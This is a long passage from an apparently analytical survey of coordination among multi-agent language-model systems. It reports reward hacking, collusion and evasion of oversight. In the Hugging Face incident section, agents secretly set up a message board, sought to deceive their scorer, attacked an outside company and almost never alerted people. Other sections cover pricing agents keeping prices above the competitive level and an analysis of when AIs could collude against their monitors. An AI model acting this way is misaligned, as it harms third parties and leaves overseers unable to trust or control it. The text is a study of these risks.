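The division of authority can make such conflicts worse. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' software scenarios, a security agent flagged a malicious package and said the release should not go ahead. The release agent shipped it anyway, because the security agent had no power to block the release. These agents had different principals, but a single firm could easily assign the same two roles. There is little other evidence about conflicting objectives under one owner. Cemri's and Khatua's teams both gave their agents a common goal, so those agents' failures had other causes.

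### What goes wrong most often

Cemri and colleagues made the best-known attempt to count these failures. Six experts read 150 records of agent teams working on programming and mathematics. They started without a list of failures and noted what went wrong until they found nothing new in further records. Three annotators then labelled small batches separately and revised the definitions until they largely agreed. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This process produced 14 kinds of failure in three categories. A language model, OpenAI's o1, then applied the definitions to 1,642 records from seven software frameworks for building agent teams.

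The category shares below are sums of the shares that Cemri and colleagues give for each kind of failure.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), departing from the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting differently from one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming something instead of asking (6.8%) |
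| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Failed handoffs in the narrow sense are rare in these data. Withholding information accounts for 0.85% of failures, ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%, and losing earlier parts of the conversation for 2.8%. The most common failure under misalignment, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, could also happen to an agent working alone. Missing and faulty checks together account for 17% of failures, much more than failed handoffs. This suggests that a designer should worry more about whether anyone checks the work than about whether messages get through.

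The data are not precise enough to justify the decimal places, however. An omission is hard to see in a transcript, and Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can have several causes that look alike. In their tests, o1 found 77% of the failures that human experts had marked, and about one in six of its labels was wrong.

The models were also old, mainly GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and some smaller ones. Newer models may well repeat fewer steps. But Shekkizhar and colleagues found lost restrictions, false assumptions and missing checks with models from mid-2026, so these failures haven't disappeared. Their study identifies which failures occur but not how often, so it doesn't show whether these failures have become rarer.

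### Coding agents whose features must fit

Although the two agents in CooperBench had equivalent roles, neither could check or finish the other's feature once work began. The benchmark therefore tests how well agents make their features fit together, separately from any difference in skill.

Researchers have since repeated the test with newer models and better tools. CooperBench (2026), the project's own report, describes a run with GPT-5.5 in May in which each agent could fetch the other's code through a shared git repository. CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* compares pairs of agents with and without shared git on the same 50 tasks. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives results for Claude Opus 4.6.

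| Models and set-up | One agent builds both features | Two agents build one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, messages only | about 50% | about 25% |
| 50 tasks, messages only | 48% | 26% |
| The same 50 tasks, shared git | 48% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5, shared git | 56% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks | 55% | 28% |

Pairs that can only send messages succeed about half as often as a single agent. Shared git removes most of this gap, presumably because an agent can read its partner's code instead of relying on a description. A pair with shared git did better than one agent in one comparison and worse in the other, and both differences could be due to chance, so we can't say which is better. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a newer model alone doesn't necessarily close the gap.

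Most of the remaining failures occurred when the two features were combined. In the GPT-5.5 run, 72% of the failed pairs with shared git produced a combined program that didn't run well enough for the tests to start. The agents could usually write their features, but no agent was responsible for combining them.

All of these success rates may be too low. Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks as broken. On the remaining 469, the published success rate for pairs with shared git rises to 59%. They use the benchmark to promote their own system, but they applied the same exclusions to every system they compared.

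Larger teams have more dependencies to manage. On 46 tasks, Khatua and colleagues found that success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for agents that act in a physical setting, average success fell much less, from 49% with two agents to 43% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable, while weaker models declined more. How much success falls as a team grows may therefore depend a good deal on the model and the task.

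### Typed interfaces and full context

A typed interface specifies the form of the data one part of a system passes to another. It might require the password-reset service to supply the lifetime of a reset link as a whole number. A program can then reject a message that leaves the number out. But it can't detect that one agent means minutes and the other means seconds unless the interface also specifies the unit. Typed interfaces therefore work best for dependencies the designer has already thought of.

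Standard message formats alone don't seem to help much. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that changing the protocol that carried the messages had no consistent effect on results. Cemri and colleagues observed failures among agents that already shared a framework and could read one another's messages. However, both findings concern how agents send messages, not whether the contents have a checked structure. Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend adding structured fields, such as one for a claim's source. None of these experiments tested typed interfaces on their own.

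A sender that passes on its full context doesn't have to guess what the receiver needs. Full context would have helped the supervisor agent that lacked the username format, but it would help much less with the 42% of failures in Khatua's study in which an agent had the information and didn't act on it. Reid and colleagues also list losing track of the task over longer contexts as a known weakness of language models. And full context can expose private data. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents paste entire files, including private contact keys, when a single fact would have been enough. A sensible compromise is to pass on restrictions word for word, name the source of each important claim, and let the receiver look up the rest.

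### Owners and acceptance tests

A named owner is responsible for one dependency, such as combining the login page with the database change. In the GPT-5.5 run, CooperBench also tested teams in which one agent built its own feature and then merged its partner's. These teams shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes. They succeeded on 61% of the tasks, compared with 51% for pairs without a lead and 56% for a single agent. (The lead directs the combining of results, so such a team is partly orchestrated.)

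Naming an owner wasn't enough by itself, though. The full arrangement succeeded on 31 of 50 sampled tasks. With a lead but no task list, it succeeded on 20 of the 48 tasks that finished, and with a lead but no scratchpad, on 15 of 46. An owner apparently needs somewhere to see what the others have done. The arrangement also took longer, because the lead typically worked for more than two minutes after its partner had finished. If the lead merged the code badly, no other agent could fix it.

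An acceptance test at the handoff checks the work before the next member relies on it. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, agents verified one another's work only where the set-up forced them to, for example when a program compared two results and reported a failure. In ChatDev, the simulated software company, reviewers approved a chess program that compiled but didn't follow the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues then changed ChatDev in two separate experiments. Giving the "chief executive" agent the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check against the overall purpose of the task raised it by 15.6%.

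Du and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that enforcing a rule works better than just writing it down. In their system, Relic, agents propose rules after repeated problems, and the software enforces the rules that the group adopts. One rule barred anyone from approving a change to a shared interface without comparing it with the written specification and supplying up-to-date test results. This rule affected 12 proposed changes in one run, and 11 of them later went into the program.

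To isolate the effect of enforcement, Du and colleagues gave finished sets of rules to new GPT-5.6 Terra agents that had no memory of how the rules came about. The agents passed 25.4% of the test cases without any rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. The advantage of enforcement over text is uncertain (95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points). The rules both assigned responsibilities and required evidence, so the experiment supports combining owners with tests but doesn't separate their effects.

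On this evidence, acceptance tests are the best place to start, as long as the agent or program that runs them can refuse the work. The security agent in the release scenario found the malicious package, but its objection had no effect. The tests also have to cover the combined result. For the repository, a useful test would register a user, request a password reset and log in with the new password. Someone who can see all three parts has to write it, because an agent given only the login page has no information about what the other parts should do.

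## Coordination that nobody designed

A designer chooses owners, tests and interfaces for a group. Agents can also act together when nobody has planned it, even when somebody has tried to keep them apart. But agents that have no effect on one another can still behave alike, so before judging such a case we have to know whether the agents were coordinating at all.

### Three explanations for the same behaviour

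Suppose three shops each use a pricing agent, and all three agents raise the price of umbrellas on the same morning. The increases may have a common cause, such as a rain forecast that all three agents read, in which case each would have raised its price even without the other shops. They may also come from mutual adjustment, where one agent raised its price and the others saw this and followed, without proposing or promising anything. Or the agents may have made an explicit agreement, where one suggested a price in a message and the others accepted.

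The prices look the same in all three cases. An experimenter could tell them apart by interfering:

| Intervention | Common cause | Mutual adjustment | Explicit agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give one agent a forecast of sunshine | It doesn't raise its price | It still follows the others | It keeps to the agreed price |
| Hide the shops' prices from one another | Nothing changes | The agents stop following one another | The agreement can last, but no agent can check that the others comply |
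| Block all messages | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | The agents can't make a new agreement |

Abrahamsson and colleagues interfered in this way when they replaced a shared store with private ones and found that the agents' joint success disappeared.

Evidence of an agreement is stronger when an agent accepts a proposal and then does something it wouldn't otherwise have done. A record of messages isn't enough to establish an agreement, because agents may break their promises, as some did in CooperBench.

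Real cases often combine these explanations. The populations in Ashery and colleagues' naming game reached a convention by mutual adjustment, but a bias that all the agents shared made one letter more likely to win.

### Riedl's test for synergy

An observer who can't interfere has to work from records of what the agents did. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) developed a statistical test for this situation and tried it on a guessing game, mostly with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent proposes a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate or see one another's guesses, and they don't know the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

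Suppose the target is 203. If all ten agents follow the same strategy, they might each guess 20, learn that the total is too low, each guess 21, learn that it is too high, and go back to 20. Ten equal whole numbers cannot add up to 203. The group can win if three agents guess 21 and the other seven guess 20, so the agents need to act in different but complementary ways.

Riedl's measures use mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which is how much knowing $A$ reduces one's uncertainty about $B$. Let $V_t$ be the group's error in round $t$, meaning the total minus the target, and let $X_{k,t}$ be the difference between agent $k$'s guess and an equal share of the target. For $n$ agents, one of the measures is

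$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

The measure is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do, after adding up how much each guess predicts on its own.

For example, suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the next total is too high if their guesses differ and too low if they match. One agent's guess gives no information about the next total, but the two guesses together determine it, so $S = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1$ bit. Information that is available only from the combination is called synergy. Now suppose both agents always make the same guess, and that guess determines the next total. Each guess is then fully informative on its own, so $S = 1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. This overlap, called redundancy, lowers the score, so a group can have a negative score even if it has some synergy.

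A positive score may also be due to chance or to trends in each agent's guesses, so Riedl compared the scores with those from scrambled records. Swapping guesses between agents removes any lasting roles. Shifting each agent's guesses in time preserves its own pattern but breaks its connection to the others' guesses in the same round.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Agents in the first condition received only the rules. The second condition added a persona, with details such as an occupation and personality traits, and the third also added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. The pooled results showed synergy in all three conditions. Agents with personas differed from one another more consistently, and the extra instruction strengthened this effect. The guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably helped to predict the group's next error only when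 agents had that instruction.

However, the instruction didn't significantly change how often groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, although groups with both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need to pursue the same goal while contributing different things.

The test is better at describing a large set of groups than at diagnosing a single one. On the measure given above, only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the usual 5% level, no more than expected by chance. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling hundreds of groups. A common cause is also hard to separate from mutual adjustment in this game, because all the agents get the same feedback, which depends on their own guesses. A persona could produce a lasting role without any adjustment if it made one agent guess high whatever the others did.

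Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low, and some Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning. All this evidence comes from one game, and Riedl didn't test whether a group does better than one agent. The method still improves on the common habit of inferring synergy from good performance, which *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) criticises.

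### Pricing agents that avoid competition

Pricing experiments provide stronger evidence of mutual adjustment. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes "autonomous algorithmic collusion" as algorithms producing prices or profits above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude. This definition covers only the outcome, so it could also include high prices or profits that result from a common cause rather than mutual adjustment.

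Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a simulated market with two firms. Each makes a product at a cost of 1 per unit. If the firms charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units in that period. From this formula one can work out what each firm earns:

| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
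|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive level) | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.93 (monopoly level) | 34 | 34 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.66, firm 2 charges 1.93 | 41 | 20 |

At the competitive price of 1.47, neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. Both would earn more at 1.93, but then each could gain 7 in one period by undercutting the other. If the other firm responds by returning to 1.47, both lose 12 in every period of the price war. High prices can therefore last without an agreement if each firm expects the other to retaliate.

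In a 2020 market experiment by Calvano and colleagues, agents set prices using Q-learning, which means they tried out prices and kept updating their estimates of what each would earn in the long run. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and they punished price cuts for several periods, less severely each period. Critics doubted that firms would use such programs, because they need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them.

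Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learning programs with language-model agents, which need no such training. In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each could see both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes to itself for the next period. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit but did not tell them to collude. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and neither was told that its competitor was a program.

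The researchers ran this 21 times with each of two prompts. The first repeated that profit was the main goal and warned against actions that would undermine it. The second mentioned that charging less than the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to clearly higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. Prices were also above the competitive level in later checks with GPT-5.2, in tests with uneven demand, and in tests with different pricing agents at the two firms.

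On average, the agents lowered their prices after the competitor did and raised them after the competitor did, with effects that faded over several periods, as one would expect if they were adjusting to each other. This makes it less likely that the high prices came only from a preference shared by two copies of GPT-4. The tests with different pricing agents also make a preference peculiar to one model less likely.

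To test whether the agents avoided price cuts for fear of retaliation, the researchers rewound runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Such plans therefore affect behaviour, but they can't be the whole explanation, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned a price war.

Agents can also avoid competition by specialising. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that competed in several products at once divided the market between them. A shared preference would more likely have led them all to the same product, so this too suggests that the agents adjusted to each other, unless the firms' costs already favoured different products.

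The main objection is that these are simulations. Fish and colleagues' main experiment has two firms, and no new competitor can enter and undercut them. They cite a study in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster, but those firms may differ from others in many ways. The experiments show that language-model agents can keep prices high without an agreement, but how often they do so in real markets is unknown.

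### How much coordination was there on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents write posts, comment on them and upvote them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents. Most presumably have no shared task or director, so the site seems an ideal place to observe undesigned coordination.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 of these agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, and they converged on and enforced the norms of particular communities. If the rewards caused the convergence, this is mutual adjustment on a large scale. But some of the convergence could have a common cause, since many of the agents may run on similar models with similar instructions. An experimenter could check by giving votes to posts at random and seeing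 whether the agents that wrote them changed what they posted.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the same statistical patterns on Moltbook as on human forums, along with some distinctive ones. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) mentions an analysis in which the top 10% of posts received almost 97% of the votes. Neither result requires coordination. Votes could become that concentrated if each agent voted on whatever the site displayed first.

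It is also unclear how much of the activity came from the agents themselves. An analysis by the security company Wiz, cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), calls Moltbook a network "any human can control". *Let There Be Claws* (2026) considers whether central promotion or outside coordination could have produced the interaction patterns. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) considers whether the posting is social at all or an "as-if performance".

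A forum with millions of members can be very active without its members ever working on a task together, because an agent that comments on a post usually doesn't need anything from the other agents. Moltbook therefore provides good evidence about conformity but poor evidence about coordination.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much smaller group of agents coordinated far more in July 2026, although their developer had meant to keep them apart. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, many of which were unintentionally impossible. Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another. They used these messages to look for ways to deceive the program they believed would score their work. This led them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

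The fullest account of how the agents worked together is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

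The message board began with one agent's request for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Over the whole period, an automatic classifier labeled about 37,000 messages as sharing information or ideas, 19,000 as questions or requests, and 6,700 as results. Agents working on the same task formed teams, and some passed on their notes before their runs ended.

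The founder of the board did this for a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The successor divided the research into several lines of work and sent hundreds of assignments, and some recipients delegated parts of their work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that led back to the successor. The successor sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, so it didn't direct the whole group. Other agents took on similar roles once the attack began. The group, which had started without an orchestrator, was now partly orchestrated by several agents that nobody outside it had appointed.

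The agents also developed rules for shared resources. They named owners and used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop one another from acting. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate with a copy announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a risky plan, and some agents ignored holds.

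All three explanations apply to different parts of this incident. Mailboxes, where agents could leave messages for a particular recipient, show how a common cause can lead to mutual adjustment. An agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. Both were responding to the clutter on the main board, and they probably ran on the same model, so a common cause is the likely explanation. Later, a third agent looked at an existing mailbox and copied the idea, which is mutual adjustment.

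Agents also agreed explicitly. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea because it would amount to social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The first agent recorded the veto and decided not to send the email.

Agents appear to have joined the attack mainly to get information about the scoring program or access to it, rather than because others ordered them to. METR had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and they found this motive in 97. A direct assignment or a division of labour played a part for 25, and helping peers or the group for 21. Hundreds of agents had switched to the attack after one of them posted a method that worked.

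To help the group, some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and "recruiters" pressured reluctant volunteers. METR didn't notice any agents that took from the others without contributing.

METR believes the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. But in the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to deceive the scoring program. METR also couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Sharing information also spread mistakes. One agent used very little evidence to predict when a wave of system resets would come and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no resets came at that time.

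This account is limited because METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Those agents made mistakes, and METR warns that they may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. The group's willingness to cooperate may also have been partly designed, since an OpenAI researcher noted that the agents in it had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Even so, the messages and the actions that followed them are much stronger evidence of coordination than anything from Moltbook. The agents on the board had a common goal and could use one another's results, so they had dependencies to manage.

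### Would highly capable systems inevitably collude?

One proposal for using AI systems that people can't fully trust is to have them check one another. A familiar objection is that systems much more capable than people would collude instead. The argument depends on five premises:

1. The systems would each get more of what they want by cooperating with one another against people than by exposing one another.
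2. They would recognise this and find a way to coordinate, by sending messages or by predicting one another's choices.
3. Each could rely on enough of the others to keep their side of the arrangement.
4. No system that refused to take part would expose or stop the rest.
5. People could not arrange the systems' circumstances so that one of the other premises fails.

The engineer Eric Drexler rejects the last of these. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he argues that collusion becomes harder as the systems' abilities, knowledge, roles and objectives become more diverse, and that designers can create these conditions. He later adapted the argument in an essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. His main example is a set of systems that answer questions. Several different systems compete to propose answers, while others act as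 critics with an incentive to find faults. The designer limits which systems can communicate with each other and gives each one only the information its task requires.

A deception fails if any one critic reports it. Suppose each critic has a 30% chance of reporting a deceptive answer. If five critics decide independently, the chance that they all stay silent is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. With ten critics, it falls to about 3%. But if the critics all run on the same model and always make the same choice, the chance stays at 70% however many there are.

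Drexler lists six conditions that affect collusion. The table compares them with what METR found.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | About 1,200 on the board |
| Succeeds even if some refuse | Fails unless all take part | A refusal didn't stop the others |
| Similar systems | Different histories and opposed objectives | About 95% ran on one model, with similar tasks |
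| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Intended isolation, but an open board in practice |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can barely see | Days of work, much of it reported on the board |
| All know that these conditions hold | They lack this knowledge | Agents openly discussed their situation and plans |

Apart from the number of systems, the incident had the conditions that make collusion easier. It therefore doesn't refute Drexler's proposal, which nobody had put into practice there. It does show that large numbers offer little protection when the systems are alike, and that designers can't assume communication is limited just because they planned to limit it.

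The cases only partly support the premise about gains. The pricing agents earned more by avoiding competition. Many of the agents at OpenAI had impossible tasks, so they all stood to gain from a way to deceive the scoring program. But some helped the group at the expense of their own task, which suggests that collusion doesn't always require a personal gain. This is also a problem for Drexler's reply, because if models tend to help other agents, giving a critic an opposing objective may not be enough to make it report them.

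The evidence that agents can find ways to coordinate is stronger. The agents at OpenAI created a channel they weren't supposed to have, and the pricing agents needed only each other's prices. But no experiment here shows that agents can coordinate a complicated deception just by predicting one another. Even in Riedl's simple game, the agents had feedback after every round.

It is less clear whether agents can rely on one another. Many in the July incident kept promises to their own disadvantage, but others ignored holds or overwrote shared work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Better models may become more reliable partners, though this would also make them more useful in legitimate teams.

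METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none of them did. One agent refused to take part in the attack but didn't report it. This is worrying, but some of the agents that considered reporting thought it wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it. Drexler's critics would have both the task and a way to do it. Researchers could test how much these two things matter by repeating such an experiment in a closed environment, giving some agents instructions to report misconduct and a direct line to a person.

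The premise that people can't prevent collusion has the least support. Changing a few lines of a prompt substantially changed how far the pricing agents raised their prices, and adding one instruction changed how Riedl's agents coordinated, so circumstances clearly matter for current models. People who expect collusion can reply that far more capable systems would see through whatever circumstances we arrange and cooperate anyway, perhaps without communicating. None of these experiments can rule that out. But collusion is inevitable only if it would happen under every arrangement people could design, and the incident at OpenAI involved nearly identical agents with an open channel and no one assigned to report them.

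## Does a group need a director?

In the July incident at OpenAI, a group that nobody had meant to connect began without an orchestrator and soon had several, as some agents started handing out work to others. This might suggest that a group needs a director and will produce one if nobody supplies it. The argument for supplying one has three premises:

1. Group work contains dependencies that something has to manage.
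2. A system with an overall view manages them better than members who each see only a part.
3. The errors, delay and cost that this system adds are smaller than the gain.

Most jobs worth giving to a group contain dependencies, though some have many more than others. Locks, conventions and scripts can manage these dependencies without a director. Whether a group needs a director therefore depends mainly on whether an overall view helps and what drawbacks come with having one.

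### Two roads

The classic case for an overall view comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who described two roads between the same two places in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In the modern version, the wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of drivers who use it. The average journey, in hours, is

$$C(x) = x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1$$

The narrow road never takes longer than an hour, so drivers who care only about their own journey all choose it. Then $x = 1$, and the average is one hour. A director who sent half the drivers down each road would cut the average to

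$$C(1/2) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

No other split gives a lower average, so undirected choice makes the average trip 4/3 as long as it would be under the best split. Computer scientists call this ratio the price of anarchy. In 2002, Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it never exceeds 4/3 on any road network where each road's delay rises linearly with its traffic. The ratio can be much higher when delays rise more steeply. For example, it is about 3.5 if the narrow road takes $x^{10}$ hours.

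Coders working in a repository could face the same choice if they can test their work either on their own machines, which always takes an hour, or on a shared server, which slows down as more of them use it.

But Pigou's example is a weaker argument for a director than it is against letting every member look after itself, because the loss arises when each driver ignores the delay they cause to others, and agents on one team needn't do that. If twenty coders all want to keep the group's average time low, and each tosses a coin to decide where to run its tests, the average is about 0.76 hours, compared with 0.75 under a perfect director. Even coders that count only their own time would split evenly if the server carried a fixed charge worth half an hour.

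### What the centre doesn't know

The director in this example also has to know how the delays work. Suppose it sends half the drivers down each road as before, but roadworks it hasn't heard about have raised the delay on the narrow road to $kx$ hours. The average under its plan is now

$$\frac{k}{4} + \frac{1}{2}$$

Drivers who can see the traffic will use the narrow road only until it takes as long as the wide one, so their average stays at one hour. The plan is therefore worse than no plan if $k$ is above 2. With $k = 3$, it gives an average of 1.25 hours. (It also does worse if the narrow road has become much faster than the director thinks, with $k$ below 2/3.)

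Friedrich Hayek made a general objection of this kind to central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge a planner would need is spread among many people, who each know different things, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics compiled for the planner leave out much of this knowledge, and what remains may be out of date by the time the plan comes back. Prices let people respond to one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a source of tin fails, the price of tin rises, and its users economise without needing to know why.

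Salemi and colleagues' blackboard is a small example of what Hayek described, because the helpers had more information about their own files than the main agent did.

Still, the objection is weaker for AI agents than for people, because a director can read another agent's entire context in seconds. Pan and colleagues cite a result by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) that, unless new information arrives from outside, a single ideal decision-maker can do better than a chain of agents with the same information. The single decision-maker could always do whatever the chain would have done, and it loses nothing in handoffs.

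Hayek argued, however, that the centre doesn't have the same information. A director that reads every agent's context has to fit all of it into its own context. In practice, as Kim and colleagues point out, agents usually have to compress what they know into messages. While working, they also discover things that no agent knew when the director made its plan, such as an undocumented quirk in the login code. And agents that belong to different companies may not be allowed to share what they know.

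A code repository without a director doesn't automatically have prices to coordinate the work, which was Hayek's alternative. No price goes up when the test server gets busy, so somebody has to build a signal that does the same job. An overall view is most useful when the relevant information is easy to collect and stays valid long enough to act on.

### When it pays to choose among agents

How much a director can gain from assigning tasks well depends on how much the agents differ. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, divide tasks into regions, such as school subjects, in which each agent has its own chance of being right. They measure the "appropriateness" of orchestration as

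$$\text{App} = \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{rand}}}$$

Here $C_{\max}$ is the share of tasks done correctly if every task goes to the best agent for its region, and $C_{\text{rand}}$ is the share if a program picks agents at random.

Figures from their own study of mathematics questions illustrate this. The middle column gives the average share of questions that people answered correctly without help, and the right column gives the average share for the language model Llama-3-70B.

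| Level of mathematics | People | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 80% | 62% |
| High school | 55% | 44% |
| College | 44% | 51% |

If the three levels are equally common, the best choice for each level gives 62% correct answers and a random choice gives 56%, so the appropriateness is about 1.11. But sending every question to a person already gives almost 60%, so choosing by level adds only about two percentage points, compared with six over random choice.

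If all the agents are equally good in every region, the ratio is 1, and there is nothing to gain from choosing among them. An orchestrator wastes time if it deliberates over which of several identical coders should write the login page. But Bhatt and colleagues' measure covers only the selection of an agent. Ten identical coders that would all start the same task can still benefit from a scheduler that gives each a different one.

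When one agent is the best at everything, the ratio is above 1, but a designer can get the full benefit by sending that agent every task. Choosing agents during the run is most useful when different agents are best at different things, or when nobody knows yet which agent is best. Bhatt and colleagues handle the second case with an orchestrator that counts each agent's right and wrong answers in each region and updates its estimates as it goes.

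Costs can cancel the gain. The orchestrator divides an agent's estimated correctness by its cost, so it may choose an agent that is right 50% of the time over one that is right 90% of the time but costs four times as much. That could be sensible for sorting photographs but not for reviewing a change to a password system.

They also tested whether people choose well for themselves. Participants earned points for correct answers and could spend some of them to hand a question to a human or an AI agent. Without advice they got 58% right, slightly less than the 60% people got in a pilot study with no help available. With the orchestrator's suggestions they got 61%. The figure rose to 65% when anyone who had made a mistake unaided also had to hand over the next question of that kind. The study had 80 participants, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Still, the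 results suggest that members aren't always good judges of when to pass work on, even though Hayek's argument suggests they should know their own abilities best.

### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues' experiments test the whole argument more directly, because they compare groups with and without an orchestrator on the same tasks. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements: a single agent and the centralised, decentralised, independent and hybrid groups described earlier. Across six sets of tasks, with one model unavailable for two of them, this made 260 configurations. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total budget, so the members of a group had to share what a single agent could use alone.

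The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a group did the work instead.

| Task | Single agent | Centralised: an orchestrator directs | Decentralised: agents debate | Independent: agents work alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
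| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

The best result was a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the worst was a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. On a sixth set of tasks, done on a computer's command line, independent agents did 1.7% better than a single agent, and the centralised group did 19.2% worse. The average change across all tasks and groups was −0.3%.

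The researchers read records of the runs to find out why the results differed so much. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news, another a company's official filings and a third the effects on its operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to cover these one after another and studied none of them in depth.

In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe and moving the materials into place. When an orchestrator split the same job among three agents, one researched the recipe, which takes a single step, and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third did anything useful, and the other two used up part of the budget.

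The centralised group, which had an orchestrator, did better than the decentralised group, whose agents debated, on the financial and software tasks, but worse on the other three sets in the table. The differences between the two were mostly small, and independent agents did worse than both on all five sets. Letting agents check one another's work therefore seems to matter more than whether the checking goes through an orchestrator.

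A director did not need to be the strongest member either. On the web tasks, Kim and colleagues also combined stronger and weaker models from the same company. For all three companies, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This is some evidence against the view that a group mainly needs a director with superior judgement.

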